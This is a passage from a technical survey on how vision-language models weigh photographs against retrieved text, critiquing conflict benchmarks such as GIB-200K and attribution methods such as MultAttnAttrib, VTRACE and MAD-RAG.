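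The assumption of independence is also less safe with real retrieval. When the retriever mistakes the church for its lookalike, the same features may cause the generator to make the same mistake. Passage B then looks like independent confirmation of an error that came from the photograph. This can't happen in GIB-200K, because the researchers wrote the false claims without running a search.

### Following the text or preferring an answer

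When a photograph shows a horse and the document mentions a cow, a model that answers "cow" may have followed the document, or it may favour "cow" whatever the evidence. To tell these apart, Basavaraj and Chandel matched items into flip pairs, so that in the second item the photograph shows a cow and the document mentions a horse. A model that follows the text answers "cow" and then "horse", and one that follows the image answers "horse" and then "cow". If the model gives the same answer both times, the researchers attribute the result to a "concept prior", a preference for that answer.

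| Model | Followed the text both times | Followed the image both times | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 15.2% | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 18% | 47% | 35.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.9% | 19% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56.5% | 15.6% | 27.9% |

They argue that a test in one direction would have counted all the same-answer pairs as text-following. That seems too strong, because one answer in each pair matches the document and the other matches the photograph, so a one-directional test would count about half of the pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, 40.9% plus half of 40.6% is about 61%, close to the 62% of all 2,000 conflict items on which the model followed the text.

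A bigger problem is that a model can give the same answer to both items in a pair without preferring that answer. Suppose the horse is in plain view in one photograph and the cow is half hidden behind a fence in the other. The model might follow the photograph of the horse, then follow the document about a horse when it can't make out the cow, and so answer "horse" both times. If a model followed the text on a share *p* of items, independently in each, it would give the same answer twice on 2p(1 − p) of the pairs. For these four models, that comes to between 42% and 47%, more than the table shows for any of them. The flip pairs do identify models that consistently follow one source, but the last column is not good evidence of a preference for particular concepts. The run with neither source measures such a preference more directly, and the ideal-observer equation already subtracts it.

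### Correct answers that a false document overturns

The benchmark takes its name from another measure, the Grounding Illusion Score. It is the share of correct clean answers that the model gives up for the document's claim when the document is false:

GIS = P(answer follows the text under conflict | answer was correct in the clean condition).

The score was 34.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 34.8% for InternVL3, 47.9% for Qwen2-VL, 62.3% for LLaVA-1.6 and 71.4% for LLaVA-0.5B. Basavaraj and Chandel conclude that, in the clean condition, much of the accuracy that seems to come from the image comes from the document.

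Their own results suggest a smaller share. LLaVA-0.5B answered about 68% of the questions correctly from the clear photograph alone. Adding the correct document raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 92.5%, while adding the false document lowered it to 24%. So on at least 44% of the questions, the model answered correctly from the photograph alone but incorrectly when given the false document. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the photograph when the two sources agreed. Either source may have been sufficient, as with the date that appears both on the stone and in the passage.

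For the four open models, the researchers also computed the share of attention that went to the image rather than the text after it, measured at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Replacing the correct document with a false one barely changed this share on average. The change was larger in the last third of the layers, where the image's share rose by nearly 4 percentage points in InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL and by about 1 in LLaVA-1.6, but fell by 1 in LLaVA-0.5B. Among conflict items, the image's share tended to be lower when the model followed the text. A randomly chosen text-following item had a lower share than a randomly chosen image-following one 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Basavaraj and Chandel treat this only as a correlation.

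### Comparing answers with and without documents

A system can look for conflict by asking each question twice, with and without the retrieved documents. If the answer changes, the documents may have misled the model. Basavaraj and Chandel tried three responses: using the answer from the image alone, keeping whichever answer the model gave with more confidence, and declining to answer. The results below are for their strongest and weakest open models.

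| Model and condition | No check | Image-only answer | More confident answer | Decline if the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, false document | 54% | 73% | 65% | 82% correct, 62% answered |
| LLaVA-0.5B, false document | 24% | 68% | 46% | 66% correct, 35% answered |
| InternVL3, correct document, heavy blur | 97% | 44% | 94% | 96% correct, 46% answered |
| LLaVA-0.5B, correct document, heavy blur | 95% | 44% | 86% | 92% correct, 47% answered |

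All three responses improve accuracy when the document is false and the photograph is clear. When the document is correct and the photograph is blurred, switching to the image-only answer cuts accuracy by about half, because it replaces mostly correct answers with guesses about a picture the model can't make out. Declining to answer leaves about half the questions unanswered, with no benefit. Even with a clear photograph and a correct document, using the image-only answer would lower InternVL3's accuracy from about 93% to 73%.

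Keeping the more confident answer looks like the best compromise in these results. Across the four models, it gains 11 to 22 points when the document is false and loses 3 to 9 when the document is correct and the image is blurred. But it needs confidence scores, which some commercial models don't provide, and the models' confidence matched their accuracy poorly under stress.

The check suits questions that the photograph can answer. A photograph of a church usually doesn't show the year it was completed, so an answer about the year will change whenever retrieval supplies the missing date. The change is then a sign that the documents influenced the answer, but it is little evidence of whether that influence was good. Basavaraj and Chandel describe the check as free because their benchmark already includes runs of every question with and without the documents. A deployed system would need a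 second run to perform it.

The study has several limitations. Its documents are captions or template sentences with one word or phrase changed, whereas a retriever returns longer passages that differ in many details. The researchers ran the three larger open models with weights compressed to 4 bits and did not compare them with the full-precision versions. They also did not measure how often people would follow the same false captions. The work is a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version seems to exist yet.

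### Why earlier studies disagreed

Studies from 2025 had reached different conclusions about which source models favour. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, reported a "blind faith in text". They had GPT-4o write a correct and a false description for each of several thousand images, then tested ten models. Among questions for which the image alone and the text alone led a model to different answers, they computed

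text preference = (answers matching the text) ÷ (answers matching the text or the image).

Models' preference for the text ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B when the text falsely described everyday photographs. The prompts already warned the models that the text might contain errors. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Training on 1,000 extra examples helped much more, raising the share of questions LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered correctly despite a false description from 28.7% to 71.3%.

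Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with wrong captions and asked four models to report the content of either the picture or the caption. Because the prompt specified the source, an answer based on the other one was an error. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had much more trouble reporting the caption than the picture, which suggests a preference for images. Qwen2.5-VL tended to report the caption even when asked about the picture, but mainly on two datasets of very small pictures. The study also identified attention heads that affect which source a model follows. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found that models favoured text on simple questions and moved towards images as questions became more complex. The gap between image-following and text-following answers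 ranged from 56.8 points in favour of the image to 74.4 in favour of the text.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer an explanation for these results. They tested four other open models on 2,765 conflict items, many with texts from Deng and colleagues. They blurred each image to six degrees and replaced varying shares of the passage's words, up to all of them, with random ones, which gave 36 combinations per item. They then fitted a formula with one weight for the image and one for the text, much like the formula for GIB-200K. The fit used only combinations in which they had degraded at most one source.

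On new items with both sources degraded, the formula's predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3. A rule that always follows the stronger source did much worse, which suggests that the models blend the two sources instead of choosing one. Adding a term for interaction between image and text barely improved the fit. The weights also worked, without refitting, for images with blacked-out pixels and passages rewritten to give weaker support.

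With clean inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, as expected when the passage states the answer and the model has to work it out from the image. A model can therefore follow the text even while giving the image more weight. On street and other real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as its image evidence, and it weighted text 0.675 times as much as images. The product is 1.94, so the model usually followed the text. On scanned documents, the figures were 1.44 and 0.661, giving a product of 0.95, and the model leaned slightly towards the image.

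By this account, a high rate of text-following doesn't by itself show a bias towards text. Both 2026 studies support that conclusion, and both find that the weights differ between models. The weights can also differ between related versions. Barua and colleagues found ratios of text weight to image weight between 1.06 and 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and between 0.56 and 0.68 for Qwen3.5-4B. An operator who replaces one model with its successor would have to measure the weights again.

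Two further studies from 2025 tested other kinds of contradiction. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked questions with false premises, such as the colour of a ball in a picture that contains no ball. Before any extra training, every model they tested, including GPT-4o, accepted the false premise or invented other details in more than 40% of its answers. The misleading text was the user's question, which offered no rival answer to copy, so the result shows a failure to reject the question more than a preference for one source.

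*KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025) altered images instead of text. When it changed an object's colour or shape, models gave the original answer only about 20% of the time, which suggests that memory seldom overrode the image. Even that figure may overstate memory's influence. Human raters judged that the new label fitted the altered image in only 76% of a sample, so some "original" answers may have been correct readings of failed edits. When the object was removed, no untrained model acknowledged the problem in more than 30% of cases. When two images of the same thing conflicted, the models pointed this out less than 1% of the time and picked one of the two answers, apparently at random.

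None of these studies tested a photograph against a conflicting passage that a retriever had fetched for it. Deng and colleagues came closest when they ranked Wikipedia text by its similarity to the question. Text more similar to the question caused more answers to depart from the image, but the passages were unrelated to the picture and did not contradict it. *CC-VQA* (2026) uses real retrieval for questions about images, but it deals with conflicts between the retrieved text and the model's memory. Passage B is a harder case than the false captions in these tests. Most of its description fits the photograph because the two churches are nearly identical, and the photograph may not openly contradict any of it.

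## Tracing evidence through attention and internal activations

Removal and conflict tests infer a source's influence from how the output changes when the input changes. Other methods use the generator's attention weights and its activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. Reading these can take a single run, whereas ContextCite needs dozens. But it requires access to the model's internals, and researchers still have to show that the values match the sources' influence.

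### What an attention weight measures

An attention weight is the share of one token's value vector in the mixture that a head adds to another token. A token's effect on the answer depends on both this weight and what its value vector contains. Suppose the token that produces the answer gives weight 0.6 to a patch of sky and 0.2 to the date in passage A. If the sky's value vector raises the score of "1893" by 0.1 per unit of weight and the date's raises it by 3, the sky adds 0.06 to the score and the date adds 0.6, ten times as much despite its smaller weight.

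An attention head's weights always add up to one, so it must assign weight even when nothing in the prompt is useful to it. Later heads and layers can cancel what an earlier head added. Image tokens also contain information from other patches, so a large weight on one does not necessarily reflect what a viewer sees there. *CausalPrune* (2026) adds that the tokens of one picture are correlated with each other, so the attention on a patch partly reflects its own importance and partly its association with patches that matter. A patch of wall beside the church door might get a high weight only because of this association. These problems show how attention can mislead, but not how much it does so in a given model.

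In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, and used 200 photographs for which the model answered correctly. They blocked the flow of information from image to text in one attention head at a time by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking a single head had little effect. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. Other heads apparently made up for the blocked one.

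They therefore blocked heads in random groups and fitted a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences. In every model, the fit explained over 77% of the variation in the answer's score on average. A head's attention to the image predicted its fitted contribution poorly. When the researchers blocked all the heads and then restored them one at a time, they needed fewer heads to recover 80% of the score if they chose them by fitted contribution rather than by attention.

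Attention did somewhat better for individual image tokens. It correlated with their importance to some extent, but many tokens with high attention were unnecessary. Only some of the tokens on the object contributed to the answer, along with a few from the background. *Where To Look?* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments that corrupted the image, in which some tokens strongly affected the output but did not consistently lie on the object in question. Viewers therefore can't reliably judge whether a map shows the true influences by how plausible it looks.

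### Heads that retrieve evidence

If most heads' attention is only weakly related to the answer, an investigator could use just the heads that retrieve evidence. According to *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), early studies of text models identified these "retrieval heads" by whether they tended to copy answers from long prompts. This test doesn't work when the evidence is a picture, because there are no words to copy.

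Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, scored heads by attention instead. They hid one relevant passage or picture among many irrelevant ones and computed, for each head *h*,

S(h) = average over question tokens *t* of [ Σ a_h(t, e), with the sum over all evidence tokens *e* ],

where a_h(t, e) is the weight that *t* gives to *e*. They then replaced the question with "N/A" and subtracted the score from that run, because some positions attract attention whatever the question. If a head gives the evidence 20% of its attention with the real question and 5% with "N/A", its score is 0.15. Across six models and four retrieval tasks, between 4.4% and 10.2% of the heads accounted for half of the total positive score.

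To test whether Qwen3-VL-8B depends on these heads, Li and colleagues masked the top 5% for each of the four retrieval tasks, all at once, by setting their attention weights to zero. The score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about long documents, and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA, a set of questions about slides. Masking randomly chosen heads lowered the scores much less, to 32.2% and 52.6%. In a narrower test, they blocked only the paths in these heads from the evidence to the question and the answer, and performance again dropped substantially.

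These experiments show that the heads matter as a group, but not that their attention to a particular passage measures that passage's influence. The paper notes that raw attention is not a causal explanation. The set of heads also varies with prompt length. Only 60% of the image-retrieval heads found with 8,000-token prompts were still in the top 5% at 128,000 tokens. But masking the heads found at either length badly damaged retrieval at the other, so the core of the set seems fairly stable.

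Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, rendered long texts as page images and looked for attention heads that attended to the lines containing the evidence. They measured attention at the first token of the answer or, in models that reason before answering, at the first token about which the model was very uncertain. Under 1.65% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B passed their threshold. Masking the top five lowered F1, a measure of agreement with the reference answer, by an average of 4.10 points across four question sets. Masking five random heads, or five that recognise text, lowered it by less than 0.7 points. More than half of the 4.10-point drop came from one set of questions about research papers, where F1 fell from 28.37% to 18.81%.

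The VERA method finds the 20 patches that get the most attention from these heads and copies the lines of text they lie on into the prompt. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's scores by an average of 21.3% relative to the original, compared with 1.1% for random text of similar length. The copied lines were on the page and already received high attention from the heads, so the model had apparently not been making full use of them. A line can therefore get high attention, even from heads that find evidence well, and still have little influence. The experiments don't cover photographs or poor scans, because they used only rendered text and the software copied the lines from the source file.

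### MultAttnAttrib: from heads to citations

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) presents an attribution method of the same name that uses retrieval heads. The method takes a document of text and images, a question and a finished answer, and returns the text spans and images that the answer is based on. Qwen3-VL-30B processes the input in one pass without generating text. The method derives the attributions from the attention of the question and answer tokens to the document.

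The first step is to select the heads, for which the researchers used 90 labelled questions, called probes. The evidence was a text passage in 30 of them, an image in 30 and both in the other 30. The model processes each probe twice, once in its original form and once with the evidence corrupted. In the corrupted version, a span of equal length from another document replaces the evidence text, and an image from another document, resized to the same dimensions, replaces the evidence image. Every token thus keeps its position, and the two runs differ only in content. A head's score on one probe is

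score = (attention to the evidence positions, original − attention to the same positions, corrupted) × w,

w = max(0, 1 − H / ln N),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the document and *H* is the entropy of the head's attention over them, a measure of how widely it spreads. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, *w* is 0. For one that divides it equally among 10 of the 1,000, *w* is 1 − ln 10 / ln 1000 ≈ 0.67. If the second head gives the evidence tokens an average weight of 0.020 in the original and 0.005 in the corrupted version, its score is 0.015 × 0.67 ≈ 0.010. The software adds up each head's scores over the probes and keeps the highest.

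To attribute an answer, the software averages the attention of the selected heads. An image's score is the mean attention over its patches. For text, the software slides a window along the document and scores each window by the mean attention over its tokens. The window is as long as the median piece of evidence in the probes. The software rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and cites everything that scores above a threshold. Images and text have separate thresholds, set at the values that gave the best results on the probes. If nothing exceeds its threshold, the software cites the highest-scoring item.

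Under this last rule, the method always attributes an answer to at least one source, so it cannot show when a retrieval-augmented system's answer came from the model's memory.

#### Results

The researchers also built a benchmark, MultAttrEval, from 20 long PDF documents containing 253 images. A vision-language model wrote each question and answer from a chosen passage, image or combination, and that source counted as the correct evidence. The test set has 608 items. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a method's citations that match the correct evidence) and recall (the share of the correct evidence that the method cites). "Prompted" means that the researchers gave the model the document, question and answer and asked it to name the evidence.

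| Method | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted, with search and captions | 0.563 | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| MultAttnAttrib | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| MultAttnAttrib, with search | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, with search and captions | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.663 |

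MultAttnAttrib clearly outperforms plain prompting of the same model. On images, where the prompted model cited too much, it raised precision from 0.477 to 0.750, while recall fell from 0.871 to 0.804. On text, it raised recall from 0.382 to 0.621, while precision fell from 0.666 to 0.572. It was also faster, taking 2.16 seconds per item compared with 15.67 for the prompted model, on documents short enough for both methods to fit in memory.

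The advantage shrinks when the prompted model gets help. In the rows marked "with search", a Cohere retriever first narrowed the document to five text chunks and five images. In two of those rows, captions also replaced the images. With both aids, prompted Qwen3-VL came within 0.02 of MultAttnAttrib on joint evidence when MultAttnAttrib had to process the whole document.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* describes its method as matching GPT-5.4, which holds for plain prompting. With the same search and captions, GPT-5.4 does much better on text (0.888 against 0.665) and somewhat better on joint evidence (0.663 against 0.601), while MultAttnAttrib stays slightly ahead on images. The retriever in these runs searched with both the question and the answer, which a system still looking for the answer can't do. The best GPT-5.4 results are therefore for checking a finished answer, and they are weak evidence of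 how well it would cite while writing one.

Another reason for caution is that the dataset has only 20 documents. The researchers divided the questions between probes and test items, and both groups probably draw on many of the same documents, so the heads and thresholds might transfer less well to a new collection. Annotation errors, however, lower the measured scores, because some documents contain near-duplicate images of which only one counts as correct.

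#### Text heads and image heads

To test whether the same attention heads retrieve text and images, the researchers ranked all 1,536 heads separately on text evidence and on image evidence. The two top-four lists had one head in common, an overlap of 0.143 (shared heads divided by all the heads on either list). The top-20 lists shared 11 of 29 heads, an overlap of 0.379, so more than half of each list also appeared on the other. The image heads lay almost entirely in layers 22 to 36 of 48, while text heads also occurred in early layers.

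The very best heads are more specialised, and one top text head ranked last for images. A method that used only heads identified in research on text models would therefore miss visual evidence, and would tend to attribute answers to passage A when they came from the photograph. Li and colleagues likewise found that text and image retrieval share some heads but not others. In their experiments, text rendered as a picture mainly engaged the heads for ordinary text.

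#### What the scores leave out

The head-selection step is called causal mediation analysis, which usually means changing one component's activity and measuring the effect on the model's output. The MultAttnAttrib score is a weaker test because it changes the evidence and measures how a head's attention responds, without testing whether the head affects the answer. A head whose attention drops sharply when the evidence is removed will score high even if later layers cancel everything it contributes. The paper criticises a simpler score, average attention, as merely correlational. Corrupting the evidence improves on that by showing that the head responds to content and not just position, but it doesn't show that the head affects the answer. The masking experiments by Li and colleagues test for that effect, but on heads selected by a different method.

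The benchmark doesn't fill the gap, since its annotations record which source supports each answer. A model other than Qwen3-VL wrote each answer from a given passage or image, and a method scores well by identifying that passage or image. The benchmark therefore can't test whether the method traces the sources Qwen3-VL uses when it answers. A panel of GPT-4o judges also rated the citations, but they too assessed whether the source supports the answer.

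In use, an operator would supply the system's own answer, which can produce misleading citations. Even if the model recalled "1893" from memory, attention heads that match repeated strings can give passage A a large weight when the software feeds the answer back in, because the same date appears there. MultAttnAttrib would then cite A with apparent confidence. An operator could run removal tests on a sample of answers to check how far to trust the citations as evidence of influence.

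### VTRACE: adding up the paths

VTRACE, whose Shapley formula divides an answer between image and text, addresses a different problem, which arises because current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In the church example, a model might first write that the building has a spire and looks Gothic, and only then give a date. The answer token can then draw on the words "spire" and "Gothic", and its direct attention to the tower may be close to zero. Methods that look only at direct links will therefore attribute the date to the model's own words.

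#### Direct links

In each layer, attention adds an update Δ(j) to the vector of token *j*. The update is a weighted sum of vectors f(i), one for each earlier token *i* and each head, where f(i) is the token's value vector in the form in which the head adds it. Yuan and colleagues first subtract from each f(i) the average over all input tokens of the same kind, image or text. Writing the result as f̃(i), they define the strength of the direct link from *i* to *j* as

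W(i, j) = average over layers of { [ Σ a(j, i) · f̃(i)·Δ(j) ]₊ ÷ ‖Δ(j)‖ }, with the sum over all heads.

The dot product measures how far the token's contribution points in the same direction as the whole update, and the subscript plus sign sets negative results to zero. Unlike an attention weight alone, this measure reflects what the token contributes. In the example of the sky and the date, the sky's large weight would no longer guarantee a strong link.

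The subtraction removes whatever all image tokens have in common. If three patches contribute 5, 5 and 6 units, they look almost equally important. After subtracting the mean of 5.33, their scores are −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67, and only the third is positive. This makes the map sharper, but it can also discard real influence. For example, if the model recognises from every part of a photograph that it is night, the subtraction removes the evidence those parts share.

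Setting negative values to zero also removes opposing contributions from the matrix. If passage B lowers the probability of "1893" but the model still gives that answer, the matrix does not show that B lowered it.

#### Paths

A table of all the direct links, *W*, can be read as a network in which each token feeds later ones. The strength of a path is the product of its links. Yuan and colleagues divide *W* by its largest entry to get Ŵ and then add up all paths of every length:

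R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends by itself, because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones. The factor γ can discount longer paths, but the default is 1, which means no discount.

A toy network shows the effect, with γ = 1 and the division by the largest entry left out. The tower patch has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer. It also has a link of 0.8 to "spire", which has a link of 0.5 to the answer, and a link of 0.5 to "Gothic", which has a link of 0.4 to the answer. The total is

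0.1 + (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Six-sevenths of the tower's contribution passes through the reasoning. A patch of sky with a direct link of 0.3 and no other paths would rank above the tower if only direct links counted, but below it when all paths are summed. Following only the strongest path would give the tower 0.4. With γ = 0.5, the tower's total would be 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2, still above the sky's 0.15.

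Multiplying links assumes that an intermediate token passes on a representative sample of the information it received, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the word "spire" may receive information about the tower's shape from the image but pass on only the fact that the sentence concerns a church. The product would still attribute part of the answer to the tower. The totals are useful for ranking tokens, but they have no natural unit, so a total of 0.7 does not mean that a token contributed 70% of the answer.

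Finally, VTRACE scores each token by multiplying its flow towards the answer by one plus the flow into it from earlier tokens. The tower patch has no earlier tokens in the toy network, so its score stays at 0.7. If a word from a retrieved passage that follows the photograph replaced "spire" in the network, with the same links, it would score (1 + 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9, of which 0.4 comes from the tower. A high score for a passage token can therefore include influence that began in the image.

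#### Balance between image and text

The last step rescales the image scores so that the totals for image and text match their Shapley shares. If *s* is the image's share, VTRACE multiplies every image score by

λ = s/(1 − s) × (sum of text scores ÷ sum of image scores).

If the image share is 0.3, the text scores sum to 8, and the image scores sum to 2, then λ is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.71. The image total rises to about 3.43, which is 30% of the new combined total. The patches keep the same order relative to one another. If either share is zero or negative, VTRACE skips this step.

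This corrects a bias that Yuan and colleagues found in earlier methods. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of those methods ranked option letters and punctuation high but included no image patches in their top ten tokens. VTRACE's top ten included seven image patches.

#### How well it works

In their main illustration, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap, which the model's reasoning refers to with words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct links, 51st by the single strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. This is only one example, and the researchers judged by eye which patch should matter.

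Deletion and insertion tests on six benchmarks provide broader evidence, with the model's written reasoning held fixed. When the tests covered image and text tokens together, VTRACE increased the average area under the insertion curve by 7.1% and reduced the area under the deletion curve by 18.0%, relative to the best of seven earlier methods. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with figures, the insertion area rose from 0.574 to 0.647 and the deletion area fell from 0.241 to 0.178.

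Most of the benefit comes from the paths. Without them, the average insertion area dropped from 0.610 to 0.470, whereas leaving out the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. In the tests on image and text together, VTRACE performed almost as well when the model's answer was wrong, with a deletion area of 0.176 compared with 0.171 for correct answers. The difference was larger with image tokens alone, at 0.398 for incorrect answers and 0.333 for correct ones. VTRACE may therefore be useful for investigating errors, whereas vStream, which was trained on correct answers, became less accurate on wrong ones.

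Deletion and insertion measure influence, so this test is more relevant than agreement with annotated evidence. However, it covers only visual reasoning without retrieval, since each question came with its image and no retrieved passages. Yuan and colleagues list multi-image and long-context problems, both normal in retrieval-augmented systems, among the settings they have not covered. The method's single scale factor for images would apply equally to the user's photograph and any retrieved pictures, and all the text likewise has a single share. To compare passage A with the photograph, an operator would have to treat each source as a separate group and measure its share by removing it.

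Long prompts could also be an obstacle. The matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens, so it has 9 million entries for 3,000 tokens and 10 billion for 100,000. At 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP needed 87 GB, but a prompt full of page scans could be many times longer.

### Reading image tokens as words

Activations can also yield a map without attention weights. A language model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vectors of the image tokens. To explain the word "tower" in a caption, software computes the score of "tower" for each image token and colours the matching patch by that score.

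In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) refined this with a method called ERCR. It repeats the reading with the picture at three sizes, so that the patch borders fall in different places, and averages the maps. It then builds a map from the words before "tower" and removes the part of the "tower" map that resembles it, since neighbouring words tend to leave similar traces.

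ERCR outscored TAM, an earlier logit-lens method, on image captions by Qwen2-VL-2B. The score rewards maps for objects that overlap outlines drawn by people, and maps for function words such as "of" that are nearly blank. TAM scored 39.10 and ERCR 44.45 on captions for COCO photographs, and 30.83 and 37.20 on a second collection, GranDf. Most of the COCO gain came from function words, whose score rose from 68.44 to 91.57, while the overlap with objects improved only from 27.37 to 29.35.

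Liang and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which measure influence more directly. Removing the highest-ranked 30% of the picture made the object's name about 9 times less likely with TAM's ranking and about 11 times less likely with ERCR's.

All of these experiments concern captions, where the words describe things in the picture. An answer such as "1893" may come from the retrieved text instead. If the date appears on a stone over the door, the image tokens there may well score high for its digits. But if the date came from passage A, the map will still show bright spots on the picture, because the software ranks every patch even when none of them supplied the answer. The map covers only image tokens, so it cannot show that the passage was the source.

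## Why the influences of image and text are hard to separate

Removing passage A from the prompt takes away its date, but it also changes how the generator processes the photograph. The drop in the answer's probability combines both effects. The photograph or the passage may also prompt the model to recall from memory a date that neither contains, which further complicates the measurement.

### Retrieved text draws attention away from the image

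In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao and colleagues compared models' attention on the same questions with and without retrieved text. They used passages already labelled as relevant so that poor retrieval could not explain the results. On OK-VQA, adding a passage cut last-layer attention to image tokens by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. The remaining attention to the image also shifted from regions that mattered for the question towards the background. Zhao and colleagues call these two changes together "attention distraction".

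The researchers could see the shift within the image only after masking out "sink" tokens, which draw heavy attention but contain nothing relevant and look much the same with and without retrieved passages. They show the shift in heat maps of individual examples and don't measure how often it happens.

Some of the overall drop happens because attention weights add up to one, so any added text takes a share. If a prompt has 576 image tokens and 24 question tokens, and attention is spread evenly, the image gets 96% of it. Adding a 200-token passage lowers that by a quarter, to 72%, whatever the passage is about. Zhao and colleagues do not report a control with irrelevant text of the same length, which would show how much of the drop depends on content. In the GIB-200K tests, replacing a correct document with a false one barely changed the image's average share.

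The drop sometimes comes with worse answers, which makes it matter more. The models answered some questions correctly without a passage in the prompt but incorrectly with one. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the same failure as "recorruption", in which added text overrides a model's correct perception of the image.

Bad passages may still explain some of these errors. OK-VQA's labels count a passage as relevant if it contains the text of the correct answer. The answer to one question, about what it is called when the player misses the ball, is "strike", so by this rule alone a passage about a labour dispute could count as relevant. The labels for *Encyclopedic VQA* and for InfoSeek, another set of questions about the subjects of photographs, are more reliable, but the same failure occurs there.

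In removal tests, D(text) can therefore understate how much the model used a passage. If the date in passage A raises the log-probability of "1893" by 3, and the passage's effect on image processing lowers it by 1, removing A lowers the log-probability by 2, and the test can't separate the two effects.

### MAD-RAG: asking the question twice

To counter attention distraction, Zhao and colleagues designed MAD-RAG, which needs no training. It puts the question into the prompt twice, once after the image and again after the passages. Because of the causal mask, the first copy can take information from the image but not from the passages. In every layer, the method then mixes what attention delivers to the two copies:

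new output at the second copy = α · (what the first copy takes from the image) + (1 − α) · (what the second copy takes from everything before it).

With the default α of 0.5, half of the second copy's attention output comes from a reading of the image that the passages could not have affected.

The largest gains over ordinary prompting were 4.76 points on OK-VQA, 9.20 on *Encyclopedic VQA* and 6.18 on InfoSeek, all with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer, gained 2.16, 6.43 and 3.27 points. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Zhao and colleagues tested several prompts on OK-VQA:

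| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, passage | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| Image, passage, question | 68.17% | 61.92% |
| Image, question, passage, question | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| The same, with attention mixing (MAD-RAG) | 70.22% | 64.91% |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounts for 4.19 points of the 4.76-point gain. For Qwen, repeating it does almost nothing, and nearly all of the 1.11-point gain comes from the mixing. Most of LLaVA's improvement could therefore come from having the question next to the answer, whether or not this changes how the model uses the image. The Qwen result is better evidence for attention distraction, but the gain is small.

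Zhao and colleagues also report that MAD-RAG corrected the answers to 74.68% of the OK-VQA questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered correctly without a passage and incorrectly with one. This figure overstates the method's benefit. Ordinary prompting fails on every question in that group by definition, so any change to the model's answers can only improve the score there. The gain over the whole dataset is the fairer measure.

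MAD-RAG also helps when the retrieved passages are poor. With text from a CLIP retriever, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 24.21% of InfoSeek questions correctly when given one passage and only 9.86% when given five, little better than the 8.01% it scored with none. With MAD-RAG, it scored 27.32% with one passage and 21.20% with five. The method helped most where the retrieved text was worst, so it seems to work partly by reducing the influence of irrelevant passages.

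The method also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model's attention had often missed the relevant part of the picture even without an added passage. The model had taken the answer from the text, and in the examples they tested, it still gave that answer after they removed the image. In these cases, mixing in the attention to the image only added noise.

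### Too much attention to the image, or too little

In *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models via Adaptive Logits Fusion*, An, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that models don't make full use of retrieved knowledge because image tokens get too much attention compared with the passage tokens that bear on the answer. Their method, ALFAR, shifts attention from the image to the passages. It also adjusts the balance between model memory and retrieved text in the final scores. An and colleagues report that it beats earlier methods by large margins across several models and benchmarks.

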